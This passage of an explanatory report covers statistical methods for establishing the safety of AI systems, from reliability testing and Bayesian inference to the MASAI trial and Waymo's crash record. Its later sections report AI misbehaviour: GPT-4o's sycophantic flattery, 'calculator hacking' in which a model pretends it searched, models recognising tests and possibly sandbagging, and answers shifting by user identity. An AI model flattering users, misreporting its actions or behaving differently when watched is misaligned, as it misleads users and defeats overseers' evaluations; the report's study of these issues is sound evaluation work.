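Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a developer would have to drive driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the paper was published.

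The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the developer would need to observe 96 deaths to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars' death rate were really 20% below the human one, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing that they were better.

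Less serious accidents are easier to study because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles driven, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's fatality rate by test-driving it before release. Waymo has since recorded far more miles, but largely by carrying passengers.

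The hospital group would have a similar problem if it wanted to show that the assistant's notes are better than typed ones. Suppose clinicians' typed notes are known to contain one serious error per 10,000 notes, and the assistant's notes contain 20% fewer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, auditors would need to check about 540,000 of the assistant's notes to have an even chance of showing the difference.

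### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

By the early 1990s, researchers had described the same limits for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

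Such strict targets can be reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a requirement of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure at that rate, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The most common bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing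 it improves the program less.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than they operate. Engineers may be able to demonstrate extreme reliability for these systems in a reasonable time. A system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing. The note-writing assistant seems to qualify, since the supplier can run thousands of recorded consultations through it at once. But someone also has to check whether each output is correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing it. If an auditor needs ten minutes to compare a note with its recording, 375,000 notes would take one person nearly 40 years of full-time work.

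Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no view about a system's reliability and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculate that, for this observer, the probability that the system will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. For the hospital group, 2,000 clean notes give an even chance that the next 2,000 will be clean, and about one chance in 2,000 that a full year's 4 million will be.

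They also doubt that redundancy easily solves the problem. In several experiments, separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could compensate for another's errors. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. The same could happen in a clinic. When three people talk at once, the assistant is more likely to write a bad draft, and the clinician is less likely to remember who said what. Clinicians who catch 95% of planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors that arise in such consultations.

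### Starting from earlier evidence

The 95% in the rule of three means that the method would wrongly pass a bad system at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this assistant meets its target. To calculate that probability, the group needs a prior, which is a view of how likely the various error rates were before the audit. Bayesian inference then updates the prior with the new evidence.

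A full prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and few people can honestly supply one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert who makes a claim about reliability but cannot be certain of it. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on such partial beliefs. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with the available evidence, updates them all, and reports the worst result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

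Suppose the supplier's record elsewhere makes the group 80% confident that the error rate is at most one in 100,000, and the group wants to claim a rate of at most one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts the 80% at exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate it allows. It puts the other 20% just above one in 10,000, where an assistant that misses the target is hardest to distinguish from one that meets it. The odds that the claim is true start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Each clean note multiplies them by 0.99999/0.9999, so after n clean notes they are about 4 × e^(0.00009n). The group needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 17,300 clean notes.

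| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in the claim after 2,000 clean notes | Clean notes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 83% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 92% | 8,300 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore make it possible to audit far fewer notes than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. The pilot adds very little in any of these cases. With a prior of only 50%, the conservative method requires more notes than the rule of three.

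The method works only if the prior belief is stricter than the claim. If the group believed only that the rate was below one in 10,000, the worst prior would put both the good and the bad possibilities right next to that figure. Clean notes would not help distinguish them, so the group's confidence would stay at 80% however many it collected.

The prior also has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12. Even this assumes the new product is like the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They accept that Bayesian inference can combine a good track record with a long test without failures, but expect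 only a modest gain in confidence. Taking the 80% from one of the scoring techniques that NASA's researchers found easy to fool would be worse than having no prior.

The calculation above treats the notes as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that without that assumption, a conservative assessor with weak prior evidence may have to become less confident as clean runs accumulate. If successes come in long streaks, a system that falls just short of the target could also produce a very long clean record. The remedy is better evidence about how one run depends on another, such as an audit that covers many clinicians.

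### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

An ordinary test of a language model asks each question once and records a pass or a fail. But these models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. To learn more from each question, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate its "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include questions with higher probabilities than any in the test.

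To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maximums, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

For example, the hospital group could run each recorded consultation through the assistant thousands of times and count how often the draft omits an allergy. Suppose the worst of 100 recordings leads to an omission once in 10,000 runs, and the worst of 1,000 recordings once in 1,000 runs. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of consultations, the worst of 10,000 would lead to an omission about once in 180 runs,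 and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on several of its Claude models. They had another model write questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

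The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large, but most of the probabilities involved were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

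These results have important limits. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. When they sampled full answers from one model and searched them for a keyword, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst probability would exceed one half. Their simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and the hospital's extrapolation from 2,000 consultations to 4 million is at the edge of that range. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users change.

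Other researchers have tried to measure these small probabilities with less computation. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from a model's internal scores, and that both worked better than running the model many times. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change.

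*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed between a tenth and a twentieth of the samples that direct testing required. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital buying a finished product will not have.

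The same experiments showed how much a single test can miss. When Angell and colleagues made each of 313 harmful requests once, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they made each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Ordinary rewording also made a great difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%.

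In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's answers to estimate the probability of rare behaviour. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the worst results, search for similar prompts that do worse, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produced extremely long answers. However, they generate the prompts mathematically rather than taking them from users. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

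### Updates, new users and adversaries

A claim about next year's consultations needs more than a large sample, because the assistant and the people who use it will change. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one and make the software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. If the supplier updates the assistant every three months, the group may finish auditing one version just as the next arrives.

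The group could treat its results for the old version as prior evidence about the new one, but it would have to justify assuming that little has changed. If it already reruns recorded consultations to detect updates, auditors could concentrate on the notes whose clinical content has changed.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well past use predicts the behaviour of a new model. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release they repeated the count on live conversations. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, but they were more accurate for eight of the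 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

Their least accurate prediction concerned a behavior they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between similar models released a few months apart.

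Williams and colleagues also tried using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the older data were still useful. A model is also less likely to recognise real conversations as a test and behave differently. Rare failures remain a problem, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

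A change in the mix of patients at a hospital can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in one note in 100,000 in ordinary consultations and one in 1,000 when an interpreter is present. If 1% of consultations have an interpreter, the group will file about 80 notes with serious errors a year. If the group opens new clinics and the share rises to 5%, that number will rise to about 240. An audit of the original clinics would not detect the increase. With a 1% share, the pilot would have included only about 20 consultations with an interpreter, which is also far too few to test for discrimination.

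Adversaries make the statistics even less reliable because they choose their inputs. Suppose a spoken phrase makes the assistant record a diagnosis that the doctor never made, and patients say it by chance in one consultation in a million. An audit of 300,000 notes would probably not include it. If someone then posts the phrase online as a way to support a benefits claim, thousands of patients might use it, and the audit's error rate could not be used to predict how many.

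Testers can search for such phrases deliberately, but Jones and colleagues point out that testers may look in the wrong place and miss a dangerous behaviour, or find one so rare that no user would ever encounter it.

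## Trials and tests before release

The hospital group can test its note-writing assistant in several ways before the rollout, and the choice of test matters as much as the number of notes. Thirty thousand error-free notes from acted consultations would satisfy the rule of three, but they would be weak evidence of how the assistant performs in a noisy clinic that is running an hour late. Every test design fixes some conditions to make the results easier to interpret, which also makes the test less realistic.

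| Design | What it holds constant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test on stored data | The cases and the right answers, so that versions can be compared | Live data, and how people react to the output |
| Silent running | Current practice, because staff never see the output | How people react to the output |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | The system, while testers vary the inputs | How often ordinary users would cause the same failure |
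| Small live comparison (A/B test) | The period and the mix of users | Any harm that nobody measures or that takes longer to appear |
| Randomised trial | On average, everything except use of the system | Other versions, sites and populations |

### Running a system silently

Tests on stored data are easy to run and repeat, but small differences between stored and live data can make a system fail. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. On stored images it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then ran it on new patients for five months, while clinicians treated the infants as usual without seeing its predictions. The score fell to 0.50 because the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

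The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The repaired model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of unobstructed ones. A silent trial can't show how surgeons would respond to so many false alarms.

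The hospital group could run its assistant silently, letting it draft notes that nobody uses while clinicians type their own. Auditors would then compare both sets of notes with the recordings. This would test the software and microphones under real conditions, including with real accents, but not whether clinicians check the drafts. The results can also be used in an assurance case. NHS staff who evaluated chest X-ray software in this way used the results to prepare their DCB0160 safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But a supplier's statement that it has run a silent trial is weak evidence without details of how the trial was run. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that these trials varied widely and had no formal guidance.

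Chatbots are harder to run silently because each reply affects what the user types next. OpenAI instead replays old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, with the unreleased model writing the next reply. This keeps the user's messages fixed, so it doesn't show how the user would respond to the new model. The researchers also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so the company still uses red-teaming to look for rare and severe failures.

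### The MASAI trial

Finding out how a system changes people's decisions requires having them use it. The best example in medicine is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers enrolled 105,934 women at four sites. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The women and the radiographers didn't know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did, because they used the software in only one group.

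In the AI group, Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images unaided. The software failed on 342 examinations, which radiologists read in the usual way. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group, which makes the results more useful to a buyer, whose software will sometimes fail too.

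| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
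| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings than those without it. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have improved as they got used to the software.

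Finding more cancers can also do harm, because some tumours would never have caused illness and treating them is unpleasant and risky. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of them were the most aggressive grade.

For this reason the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. They did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers,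 because the confidence interval includes no change.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI support, but finding a harmless tumour raises it as much as finding a deadly one. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after screening, in the AI group and 93 in the other. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be cancers that standard reading would find at the next round, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Results from later rounds should help to distinguish these.

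### What MASAI supports elsewhere

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that one radiologist can safely read most mammograms in a Swedish screening programme that uses the same software in the same way, but it is weaker evidence for other products. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which radiologists using AI found only 4–5% more cancers. They suggest that the software, or how radiologists used it, may explain the difference. Neither study used MASAI's procedure, so a hospital that uses a different product and workflow can't assume it will find 29% more cancers, as MASAI did.

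Even a new version of the same product needs its own evidence. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, a mammography program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian images. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. This suggests that the upgrade does no harm, but stored images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

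The MASAI trial tested the software together with 16 radiologists, all but two of whom had more than five years' experience. They were told to recall every woman in the software's highest risk category unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. False positives could rise sharply at a hospital where staff defer to the software. The trial also used one manufacturer's mammography machines in a programme that recalls few women, and it didn't record ethnicity, though up to 35% of the women invited were of immigrant background. A new site could first run the software on its own patients without showing radiologists the scores, then monitor its recall rate closely once radiologists start using them.

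A trial like this also takes a long time. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. If the hospital group's supplier updates the assistant every three months, it would release 19 new versions in that time. A smaller trial during the rollout would be more practical. The group could give the assistant to a random half of its clinics first, have the rest keep typing for three months, and have auditors compare the notes. It should randomise whole clinics, because a clinician who uses the assistant in the morning may write differently without it in the afternoon. As in the pilot, notes from the same clinic would provide less information than the same number of independent notes.

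### When a trial finds no difference

AI developers worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Test scores support this concern. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But a high score on written questions doesn't show that an untrained person could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

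In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

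Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices, though news reports could easily present the result that way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. MASAI also found no significant difference in its main outcome, but it could rule out an increase of more than 18%, while Hong and colleagues cannot rule out a doubling.

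The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than that. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some other results suggest that AI did help a little. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI access raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

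The result also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%. Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. However, they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

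The result applies to models from mid-2025. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only after six weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer could still cite the trial in a safety case for a model released in late 2026, but it would have to show that the new model helps novices no more than the old ones did.

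### An update that users liked

Even a large randomised comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

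OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally scored well on stored test questions, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

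A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because people often like being agreed with, and their approval partly reflected the model's sycophancy. The company had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

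The hospital group would make a similar mistake if it relied on a survey of its clinicians, who may prefer short, confident notes even when these leave out a patient's doubts about when the pain began.

OpenAI promised that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a proxy or an expert's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A new test for sycophancy won't catch the next unexpected fault, but the replay method may help, because an automated auditor searches the new model's replies for misbehaviour that nobody has listed. A retrospective check found that the method would have caught GPT-5.1's calculator hacking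 before that model's release.

### Models that recognise a test

All these designs assume that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. For a mammography program, this depends on whether the test data resemble the data it will see in use. A language model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," during a test they called "somewhat clumsy".

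*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 746 transcripts, a mixture of both kinds, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

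A model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of several models, and found at most small effects on their answers. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition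 Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Models may also respond to who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, in which they gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 different user identities, indicated by details such as an email address. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would do what they had just said they would, and they graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request with suspicion. Under her name, 22 of 24 models from several companies reported lower confidence, and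 the drop was statistically significant for 16.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had intended this. They had tried several tasks in a pilot and expanded the ones that showed an effect, so the study shows the behaviour exists but not how common it is. Tasks with clear right answers seemed less affected. The behaviour is also becoming harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, although their answers still shifted.

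### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to use real inputs. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all traditional tests as tests. Silent running also uses real inputs, because the hospital's assistant would work on real consultations. Acted consultations, with clear voices and invented patients, would be easier to recognise as tests.

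Replays still contain clues. Li and colleagues found that models' judgements depended partly on which company's model had written the conversation, even after the tested model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which developers can do easily but outsiders often can't.

Agents that use software tools are harder to replay, because a web page or file may have changed since the original session. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model used to tell real sessions from imitations mistook the imitations for real only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original files and records of earlier responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

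Testers can also vary details that a model might react to, for example by running the same task from an ordinary account and from a known evaluator's account and comparing the results. The wording of questions also matters. When the British government's AI Security Institute asked models whether they were human, the phrasing explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers and the choice of model explained 10–18%, so a test that uses one phrasing could easily rank the models wrongly.

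Testers may be unable to fully prevent models from recognising tests for the most dangerous behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so such a task is itself evidence of a test. Testers can measure how often a model recognises the test and report that rate alongside the result. With access to the model's internals, they can also counteract the effect of recognition on its behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

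Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, without cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that such sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Each is right about different failures. Sampling would probably have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which was common, but a developer can't wait for a user to ask for help with a weapon before testing how the model responds.

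## Evidence from systems already in wide use

A hospital group that has put its note-writing assistant into 50 clinics can use records of clinicians' edits, complaints and mistakes to see how they treat the drafts when they are busy. If staff reported 30 serious errors last month, that number could be alarming or excellent, depending on how many notes clinicians approved, what they counted as serious, how many errors nobody reported, and how many errors the same people made when they typed notes themselves.

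To turn such records into evidence, the group needs an outcome definition that two auditors would apply in the same way, such as "a wrong or missing drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis that could change treatment". It also needs a count of the opportunities for that outcome to occur, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the assistant. Reporting has to be complete, or someone has to measure how many cases it misses.

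Exposure, such as miles driven, is often the hardest of these to obtain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines the annual rate of driverless car incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles on American public roads. The number of incidents is rising, but the framework gives a 91% probability that the trend is "mitigating" once mileage is taken into account. The overall confidence rating is only medium because the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated.

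### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its crash data and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

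| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts here follow from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals were calculated as if the human rates were exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on only three crashes. That count is provisional, since Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived. If five more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

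When Waymo compares its safety record with that of human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles and the human mileage total includes both vehicles' miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would therefore overstate Waymo's relative risk by about three-quarters.

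The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The confidence interval does not include uncertainty about the adjustment, which may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

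Location matters even more. The human benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix. Within each city, Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A driverless fleet with three crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than the human average, but if it does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.8 and the fleet's crash rate is about 38% lower.

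The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction. The latest figures, which run to June 2026, show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this type, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88.

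Other drivers may cause most crashes involving driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal reports from several driverless car companies. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them.

### Disputes over the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

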